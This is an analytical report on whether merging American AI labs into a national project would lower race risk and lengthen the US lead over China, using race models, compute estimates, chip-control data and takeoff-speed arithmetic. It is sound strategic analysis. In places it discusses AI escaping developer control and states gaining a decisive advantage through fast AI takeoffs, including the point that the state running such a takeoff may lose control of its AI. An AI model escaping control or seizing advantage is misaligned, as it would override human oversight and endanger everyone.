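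Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay L, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, where g is the restrained pace as a fraction of full speed. With g = 0.5 and a delay of one year, the lead equals six months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing outside evaluators inside the firms, but the delay would probably be longer between two secretive national projects.

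This seems to contradict the Oxford result that ignorance is safest because the two models concern different kinds of information. In a race where each team chooses only once, a team that learns a competitor is close has a reason to cut safety. When competitors can respond to each other, quick detection makes cheating less attractive. Governments that watch each other for years are closer to the second situation, so secrecy between two national projects is more likely to be a danger than a protection.

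Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model is bleaker because a firm that stops can't start again. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. If they learn quickly enough, they always stop eventually, although each would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

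A greater danger doesn't necessarily make competitors more careful. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the race between the United States and China as a contest to move first. In the model, both suffer from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm doesn't affect either's choice between deploying and waiting. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good. The paper's disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to be about whether one competitor's restraint reduces the danger. Restraint reduces it much more when that competitor is well ahead, and so controls the most advanced AI, than when an equally advanced rival carries on.

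### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

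Each game lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they were tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither predicted effect appeared. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% cap as with a 60% cap, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

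The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, which ignored first-round choices, it was not significant (p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate linked being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play.

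The imitation result deserves more weight, and it fits the worry that one reckless competitor makes others reckless too. But it is weak evidence about merging labs. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show whether fewer competitors behave more safely. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Competition inside one project

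A merger might not end competition even at home, because teams within a project can race each other. In 1952 the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The two labs were rivals in warhead design for decades, even though they worked for the same government and had the same enemy in mind.

Even so, a rival's victory harms the losing team much less when both teams belong to the same project. The losing researchers keep their jobs and can use the winner's discoveries, and a director can order teams to share results or stop work. In the Oxford model, that means low enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.1 would run a risk of about 22%, compared with 60% at 0.4. Internal competition would weaken the case for a merger, but the case would still hold as long as the director wanted caution. A director under orders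 to beat China could use the same authority to rush every team.

### Can competition reward safety?

The race models treat safety only as a disadvantage to the lab that invests in it, so they can't show any benefit from competition. Forethought describes three ways competition might produce a race to the top on safety. Labs have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A single project would lose most of these incentives.

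Races to the top work best for failures that customers notice. A company will drop a coding assistant that deletes its files, so labs have good commercial reasons to prevent that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable safety investment against many types of accident, but finds signs that labs neglect catastrophic risks, including reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can't easily tell whether a model has a 1% or a 5% chance of escaping control, and after a catastrophe it would be too late to switch suppliers. Races to the top are therefore a reason not to merge labs when the concern is everyday safety, but a much weaker one when the concern is the disasters that usually motivate proposals for a national project.

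### Slowing separate labs without a merger

A government could also regulate the labs without merging them. Gan's common rule does this, and in that model it reduces risk far more than removing a competitor does. But the rule has to limit speed. The White House Accord audits safety but doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. Even if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race harder. If only one lab slowed to the coordinated pace while the other two chose their own, the risk would still be 57%.

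Sharing the winnings is another option. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by each developer to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, so effective enmity falls. Suppose the five labs with an enmity of 0.4 each pledged three-quarters of the prize to causes they valued 80% as highly as winning it. By the paper's formula, their effective enmity would drop to about 0.12 and the risk would fall from 60% to about 25%. That is lower than the 35% risk for two state projects whose enmity stayed at 0.4. The pledge might be hard to enforce, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

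The contest would also disappear if every lab in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Unlike a merger, which pools secrets within one country, publication would also give them to foreign rivals, an effect that Gan leaves out.

American regulation, like a merger, would apply only to American labs, and a rule that slowed only those labs would shrink the American lead. A merger might protect the lead better by pooling chips and staff. But in these models, a binding speed rule reduces the race at home at least as much as a merger does, so the case for a national project has to rest mainly on how it would affect competition with China.

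## How much would pooling labs add to a country's lead?

The main attraction of a merger is that it might lengthen America's lead over China. At recent growth rates, combining the chips of the five best-equipped American labs would add at most about eleven months to that lead, and probably much less.

### The case for "The Project"

The best-known argument for pooling is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and allied democracies would join under a pact like the one Churchill and Roosevelt made to pool their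 work on the atomic bomb.

He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also defends it as the only sane option. He argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would make existing weapons obsolete, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. He thinks start-ups couldn't keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and that competition could push them to rush through the most dangerous period. He expects a single project to have the best scientists and "every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI), which should give it a longer lead.

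The project could then "spend some of our lead" on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines safety tests with ambiguous results and a decision about whether to delay the next training run by three months. A lab with an American competitor three weeks behind would lose first place by waiting, while a merged project nine months ahead of China could wait and still be six months ahead. He admits he isn't confident a government would handle such decisions well. In his example, the decision comes just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model, which would leave hardly any lead.

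In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI and cloud companies and top priority for their supplies. It did not call for a merger, so Congress could have followed the advice and still had five competing labs.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that AGI would be a technology with many uses, not a single wonder weapon. They thought a secret military program would lose the public's trust and could start a race that China might win, since it builds power plants much faster. They preferred to copy the Apollo program, which was public and run by civilians. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, which would be roughly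 $100 billion a year today.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year by May. Government funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project would add only about a tenth to that, so most of the gain would have to come from combining what the labs already have.

### How his forecasts have turned out

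*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the model he cited scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. By May 2026 the best score was 94%. He also predicted models that would work on a problem for much longer before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them four months after the essay. He correctly predicted that electricity would hold back data center construction.

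The political predictions were much less accurate. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. Aschenbrenner had warned against building the most important data centers in the Gulf states, but the US government approved the export of 70,000 advanced chips there. It also loosened its chip controls on China, although he had expected it to tighten them.

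Events since May have moved somewhat closer to what he predicted. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and tightened chip controls in November. But it did both by regulating separate companies, and the labs have still not merged. He predicted the project by 2027 or 2028, so that forecast could still come true.

According to the scorecard, the split arises because his method suits steady trends, such as the growth of computing power, better than it suits elections and coalitions. A national project depends on both computing power and politics. Nobody can calculate whether Washington would run one well, but we can estimate how much computing power it would gain.

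### What a merger is worth in months

Suppose a project's computing power grows by a factor g each year, and a merger suddenly multiplies it by k. The project now has the computing power that it would otherwise have reached after t years, where gᵗ = k. Solving for t gives:

t = ln k / ln g

A merger that triples a project's computing power saves about 14 months if that power was already growing 2.5-fold a year, and about 9 months if it was growing 4.6-fold a year. The faster computing power is already growing, the less time a merger saves.

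Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supplies figures for k. It estimates the computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. The total is 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's alone. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so 4 is a reasonable value for g.

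| What the project would control | k, relative to OpenAI | Months gained at g = 2.5 | At g = 4 | At g = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 2.6 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All five labs | 3.5 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Every AI chip that the five largest US cloud and internet companies own | 8.1 | 27 | 18 | 16 |

The last row is the closest to Aschenbrenner's "every GPU". Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100 equivalents. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Those chips are also used to choose what people see on Instagram, and thousands of companies rent them. A government could take them all only by shutting down much of this activity.

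The estimates are rough. OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind's range is wider still. But because the formula uses logarithms, errors in k have a limited effect on the gain. If k were 5 instead of 3.5, the gain at g = 4 would rise from 11 months to 14.

### Why eleven months is an upper bound

The formula treats eleven months of growth in computing power as eleven months of progress, but progress also depends on better methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that more computing power and more efficient algorithms contributed about equally, each improving AI by a factor of roughly three a year. A merger would provide the chips at once, but not the discoveries researchers would have made during those eleven months. If chips account for half of progress, the gain falls to about five and a half months. The true gain is probably between these two figures,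 because researchers with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner.

The labs also use different chips. Google designs its own, Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's as well as Nvidia's, and OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt one lab's software to another's hardware, and chips in distant data centers are harder to use for a single training run. Anthropic's experience with three kinds of chip suggests that this is manageable, but the work would use up some of the months gained by pooling.

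About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers. A government could stop serving them and double the chips available for research, which would add another six months to the lead at g = 4. But customers' payments help buy the next year's chips. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Congress would have to replace whatever part of such spending came from sales.

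The formula leaves out a possible gain from pooling secrets. If the labs have found different improvements, a merged project could combine them. Nobody outside the labs knows how much their discoveries overlap, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly tied, which suggests that none of them has a major improvement the others lack.

Pooling the labs would add to the lead only once, because there would be no second group of large American labs to absorb. If the five labs merged in January 2027, the project would immediately be up to eleven months ahead of where OpenAI would have been. Three years later, it would still be at most eleven months ahead. To extend its lead further, the project would have to grow faster than its rivals.

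The potential gain may also be shrinking, because the market is already concentrating chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's chips. If two equal labs ended up with nearly all the chips, merging them would double the leader's computing power and save six months at g = 4.

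### If both countries pool

A gain of even five months would be large next to an American lead that most tests put at between three and eight months. But Beijing could merge its labs too. If both countries' computing power grows at the same rate g, the American lead changes by:

ln(k_US / k_China) / ln g

If merging labs multiplies the leading lab's computing power by the same factor in both countries, say k = 3.5, the American lead doesn't change. A merger helps most where chips are most scattered, and that may well be China. If k were 5 in China and still 3.5 in the United States, the American lead would shrink by three months at g = 4. If k were 10 in China, the lead would shrink by nine months.

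No good public figure for k exists for China, because Epoch AI's ownership data group all Chinese customers together. An estimate of China's computing needs in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a hint. It assumes five big companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent) do much of the training, alongside ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked groups. If the five big companies had equal shares and everyone else had nothing, k would be 5. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not among the five, so a merger might multiply their computing power many times.

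The total for China is a little more certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and estimated about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The separate estimate based on need was almost the same, but it depends heavily on a guess about how many chips sit idle.

A complete Chinese merger would have more chips on paper than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, but fewer than half as many as the five American labs together. Pooling is therefore more useful to Washington as a response to a Chinese merger than as a first move. The comparison overstates China's position, since the Chinese total includes chips that run shopping sites and surveillance cameras. Huawei's chips may also perform below their specifications.

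### What a merger would cost

Forethought weighs these gains against more bureaucracy and less innovation, and doubts that the United States would speed up overall. The merger would add to the lead only once, while a slower pace would reduce it every month. If the merged project advanced 20% more slowly than the leading lab would have, it would lose an eleven-month gain in about four and a half years and a gain of five and a half months in a little over two. At half the lab's speed, it would lose the eleven-month gain in 22 months.

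On this reasoning, a government should merge its labs late, shortly before the period when the lead matters most. Aschenbrenner wants an earlier merger because he thinks officials would need a couple of years to secure the labs, learn the subject and get the merged organization working, and that a last-minute takeover would be chaotic. Both arguments have merit, so the window for a merger is narrow, and a government would have to choose when to act without knowing how soon the critical period will come.

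Aschenbrenner's history of the atomic bomb shows how slow officials can be. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter, thought official sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. A delay that long would cancel everything the five American labs could gain by pooling their chips. However, the delay came before the Manhattan Project began in earnest, and once the project had money and authority, it moved extremely fast.

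A single project might also try fewer ideas. Suppose each of five independent labs has a 20% chance of making a particular breakthrough in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, and the others can then learn from it. A single project pursuing one approach would have a 20% chance. Chessen and Martell want the government to fund alternatives to today's dominant methods because China might find a better one. A merged project could keep five teams on five approaches, much as the Manhattan Project developed several ways of making bomb fuel at once. But its director would have to keep funding approaches that he or she expected to fail, whereas separate companies can each choose their own.

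Researchers might leave as well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and the board reinstated him within five days. Aschenbrenner's project would subject its core staff to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and many researchers would have enough money to refuse. Losing researchers should matter less over time if AI takes over their work, as Aschenbrenner expects, which is another reason to merge late.

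### Evidence from other industries

Governments have often merged companies into a "national champion" to compete abroad, and the record partly supports the critics. Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter, in *Competing at Home to Win Abroad* (2001), studied a broad range of Japanese industries. They measured domestic rivalry by how much companies' market shares shifted over time. Industries with more rivalry had larger shares of world exports, especially where research spending was high. Industries protected from imports tended to have weaker exports.

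The finding fits the worry that a lab without competitors would slow down, but it concerns success over many years in ordinary markets. In a race lasting a year or two, ending duplicated work might speed up progress more than the loss of competition would slow it.

Individual attempts to pool companies have had mixed results. In 1968 the British government backed a merger of the country's main computer makers into ICL to compete with IBM. ICL needed government help to survive in 1981, and Japan's Fujitsu bought control of it in 1990. Airbus, which European governments built up from several national aircraft makers, took about three decades to overtake Boeing in deliveries. Both companies were trying to catch up with an American leader. The American labs are already ahead, so they have more to lose from a badly run merger.

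In Japan's memory-chip program of 1976 to 1980, five electronics companies shared research while still selling competing products. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies led the world memory-chip market. AI labs could also share some research, but they would find it harder to decide what to hold back because they compete mostly on research.

### Chip controls as an alternative

The United States can also lengthen its lead by reducing China's computing power, while American labs continue to compete with each other. Export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies got around the controls partly by renting chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated that these rented chips were equivalent to about 1.03 million H100s, more than a third of China's total, though it considers this the least certain part of its count.

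A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license for advanced chips going to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or only about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across them. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also restricts chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

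If China lost all its rented chips, its total would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million. By the same formula, it would need four months to make up the loss at g = 4 and six months at g = 2.5. This delay is shorter than the upper bound for an American merger, but cutting off the rented chips would not require reorganizing the American labs or reduce domestic competition.

The effect on individual labs could be much larger. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Moonshot's plans, that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If that meant progress at half speed, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. Chip controls would then widen the lead continuously, which a merger can't do.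 Zhipu's next flagship model is also late, and the new rule could push it into 2027. But one source attributes part of the existing delay to American labs' defenses against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

Chip controls also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of about 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's main source of AI computing power.

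The US government also changes its export rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An H200 is rated at about the same raw speed as an H100. If the department approved the sale of a million H200s, China would gain roughly what the November rule could take away.

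## At what takeoff speeds is a lead decisive?

A lead of three to seven months would probably be decisive if takeoff lasted three months, but probably not if it lasted five years. Most current forecasts fall between those durations. In that range, the outcome depends largely on whether the follower speeds up along with the leader.

### Comparing the lag with the takeoff

Bostrom made the basic argument in *Superintelligence*. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, because even close competitors are usually months apart. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will ever be far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

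Gaps of months or years were normal in Cold War technology races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but its first thermonuclear device only nine months after the American one. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

If the follower lags by L and takeoff lasts T, the leader is L/T of the way through its takeoff when the follower starts its own. China's lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and a more recent estimate is about three months.

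| Takeoff duration | Three-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | The leader finishes as the follower starts | The leader finishes four months before the follower starts |
| One year | The leader is 25% through when the follower starts | 58% through |
| Five years | 5% through | 12% through |

If both states follow the same path, the follower finishes as many months behind the leader as it started. The length of the takeoff determines how strong the follower is when the leader finishes. With a three-month lag and a five-year takeoff, the follower is 95% of the way through at that point, so its AI may be nearly as good. With the same lag and a three-month takeoff, the follower is only just starting.

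A merger of American labs would matter most in takeoffs of about a year. Pooling chips could add at most about 11 months to the American lead, extending a three-month lead to up to about 14 months. That is longer than a one-year takeoff but less than a quarter of a five-year one. In a three-month takeoff, a three-month lead would let the leader finish by the time the follower started, even without the merger. A matching merger in China could cancel the gain.

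### Kokotajlo's argument for slower takeoffs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that no single project could get far ahead, since progress would be continuous and spread over many competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's prediction but disputed that conclusion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

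Kokotajlo started with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily beat planes built 30 years earlier. Any great power of 1910 could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way. He concluded that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years before, with odds of about 90%.

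If a 30-year lead is decisive at the ordinary rate of progress, a three-year lead is enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of less than four months is enough when it is 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

The same arithmetic gives the acceleration a at which a lead of L years becomes decisive. If a decisive lead requires D years of ordinary progress, then a = D/L. If D is 30, a seven-month lead becomes decisive when progress is about 50 times faster than usual, and a three-month lead when it is 120 times faster.

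### Is 30 years the right figure?

Kokotajlo's examples mostly compare weapons, but conquest also takes fuel, spare parts and soldiers to hold territory. If the German army of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would have found little fuel and few parts for its tanks and aircraft. The United States had an overwhelming technological advantage over the Taliban for 20 years, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

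Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for the premise. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, 61 years after the United States, yet its arsenal already makes attacking it extremely dangerous. A technological lead of 30 years, or even 60, may not be decisive unless it includes a way to defeat nuclear retaliation.

In some fields, however, less than 30 years is probably enough. Defenders of computer networks can be helpless against methods that are only a few years newer than their own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give cyberspace as an example of a field where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

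The required acceleration changes in proportion to the premise:

| Ordinary progress needed for a decisive lead | Acceleration needed with a seven-month lead | With a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 17-fold | 40-fold |
| 30 years | 51-fold | 120-fold |
| 100 years | 171-fold | 400-fold |

These figures refer to technology in general, including weapons. AI software might improve 50 times faster than usual while shipyards and missile factories barely speed up. The leader would then have designs for much better weapons than it could build.

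### The error Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead measured in discoveries as the same thing as a lead measured in time, and so assumed that a project could start with a three-year lead and keep it for several years while progress accelerated. But if everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many unshared discoveries to stay three years ahead.

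He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. At 10 meters per second they are 30 meters apart, and at 30 meters per second they are 90 meters apart. The distance, which represents the idea lead, triples while the clock-time lead stays at three seconds.

This assumes that each project relies only on its own discoveries, but projects also learn from published research, products and departing employees. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

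If both sides accelerate equally, faster progress does not make a lead more decisive. Tenfold acceleration cuts the required lead from 30 years to three, but it also cuts a seven-month lead to three weeks. The leader still has only seven months of the 30 years of ordinary progress it needs.

### Private and shared acceleration

The effect of tenfold acceleration on a seven-month lead depends on what happens to the follower:

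- If both speed up at once, the idea lead stays at seven months of ordinary progress, and the follower can cover it in three weeks.
- If the follower speeds up just as much, but seven months later and without help, the idea lead grows to 70 months of ordinary progress. The clock-time lead stays at seven months.
- If the follower never speeds up, the idea lead reaches 115 months of ordinary progress after a year. The follower would need more than nine years to reach the leader's position.

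Kokotajlo's original arithmetic works when the follower has to repeat the acceleration by itself. The leader's lead in ideas is then the acceleration multiplied by its lead in time (a × L). At about 50-fold acceleration, a seven-month lead becomes 30 years of ordinary progress, as he first supposed.

Most real cases would involve some sharing. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and makes ten months of ordinary progress every month for a year. It keeps a share p of that progress private, and the follower advances only as fast as the public part allows. After a year, the idea lead is 7 + 120p months of ordinary progress. The follower moves at 10(1 − p) times the ordinary pace, so the clock-time lead is (7 + 120p) / (10(1 − p)) months.

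| Share of progress the leader keeps private | Idea lead after a year, in ordinary progress | Follower's pace | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 months | 10 times ordinary | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 19 months | 9 times | 2 months |
| 30% | 43 months | 7 times | 6 months |
| 50% | 67 months | 5 times | 13 months |
| 90% | 115 months | Ordinary | 9.6 years |

The clock-time lead shrinks if the leader keeps less than about a third of its progress private, and grows if it keeps more. With a starting lead of three months, that threshold is about 18%. Even in the last row, the leader is less than ten years of ordinary progress ahead, short of Kokotajlo's 30-year standard.

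After finding his mistake, Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible in a takeoff lasting several years. He guessed that a company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start. His figure is a share of all relevant research, while the table's is a share of the leader's own progress, so their similarity proves little. But both suggest that a leader could widen its lead without keeping everything secret.

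### What a secretive national project would change

American labs currently share much of their progress, often unwillingly. They sell access to their models, and competitors can train on the answers. They publish some of their research, and their employees change jobs. A secretive national project could keep a larger share of its progress private by not selling its best models, not publishing and restricting its staff. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading labs "go quiet", and several either attract huge investments or come under state ownership with almost unlimited funding.

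Money is one reason a state could keep secrets for longer than a company. Kokotajlo lists lost sales as a force that shortens leads, because a company that hoards its discoveries earns less, while competitors that sell theirs can buy more chips. A government can tax the whole economy, including the AI companies outside its project, and can collect more as AI adds to the economy.

Christiano largely accepted this distinction between companies and states. He doubted that a company could gain a decisive advantage, but agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. He thought this would take less time as economic and technological progress sped up. On his view, one dominant state becomes more plausible if a state, rather than a company, controls the leading project. But China is also a major power, and can tax its economy and hide its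 research as the United States can.

Even without theft, a follower may rediscover the leader's secret advances, especially once it knows they are possible. The near-tie among the top American labs suggests that this happens often. If China could repeat the whole takeoff unaided, perfect American secrecy would preserve the clock-time lead of three or seven months but not lengthen it.

The United States might also gain from secrecy because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. An American national project could study Chinese work while revealing nothing of its own. That would give Beijing a reason to stop Chinese labs from releasing their weights, which it could do much faster than it could build new chip factories.

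### Would a rival see it coming?

A long takeoff gives the trailing state time to respond. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for racing to superintelligence on its own assumptions. They conclude that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power extremely rapidly or discontinuously. If military power grew gradually, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. They could also see where the leader was heading and interfere before it got there.

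They admit that gradual progress could still be decisive if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they consider that unlikely. Their argument is strongest for takeoffs of several years. In five years, a government can notice the danger, reorganize its labs and build data centers. In one year, it can do the first two but can't build a modern chip factory from scratch. In three months, it may not even have decided whether the intelligence reports are right.

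Katzke and Futerman also point out that a lead is most likely to be decisive at the same takeoff speeds at which developers are most likely to lose control of their AI. So even if a three-month takeoff would leave one project dominant, the state running it might not be in charge. It would have to make its AI safe with almost no time for testing, while the AI improved from week to week.

### Current forecasts

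Forecasters define the start and end of a takeoff differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The AI Futures Project measures from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten. The takeoff as this report defines it would be somewhat shorter, because an automated coder still needs people to choose and interpret experiments.

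If takeoff lasts two years, a leader with a three-month lead is 13% of the way through it when the follower starts, and a leader with a seven-month lead is 29% through. Lifland's median is therefore well within the range where the length of the lead does not determine the outcome.

Chan and colleagues estimated how quickly AI progress would accelerate once AI systems did all of the research. Their group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

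Their estimate depends on the returns to research effort, r. Better AI provides more research labor, but each new improvement is harder to find. If r is above 1, the extra labor more than makes up for the harder problems, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. Earlier work on three subfields of AI gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the plausible range included values below 1 in two of the three.

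Using averages from those studies, Chan and colleagues calculated that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the previous one. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that r stays the same and that no shortage of chips or data slows progress.

The same model shows how an accelerating takeoff changes a lead. In a continuous version, progress becomes ten times faster after 15 months. Suppose a follower takes the same path a few months later:

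| | Three-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage in software when it fully automates research | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Leader's advantage when its progress is ten times faster | 14-fold | 69-fold |
| Follower's pace at that moment, relative to today | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |

If software quality means efficiency in running AI, a 14-fold advantage lets the leader run 14 times as many AI workers as the follower on the same number of chips. The follower would match the leader's current level three months later, but the leader might do a lot with that workforce in the meantime. The share of the takeoff completed, L/T, understates the gap in an accelerating takeoff because much of the progress comes near the end.

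Luck could let the trailing state overtake the leader. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the same averages but treats discoveries as random events. If progress consists of many small discoveries, it becomes infinite in the model after 16.65 months, so the model must stop being realistic before then. If progress depends on a few large discoveries, the chance of reaching that point within a year is 14% to 20%. A three-month lead is fairly safe when discoveries are small and frequent, but a single lucky breakthrough could overturn it when they are large and rare.

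Forethought's estimate concerns technology in general, which is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, their combined research effort should therefore grow much faster than before.

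Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade implies an average acceleration of tenfold. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress, and a three-month lead two and a half years, if the follower had to repeat the progress unaided. Both are far short of Kokotajlo's standard of 30 years, so today's leads would not be decisive even under this forecast, unless progress was much faster than average at the critical time.

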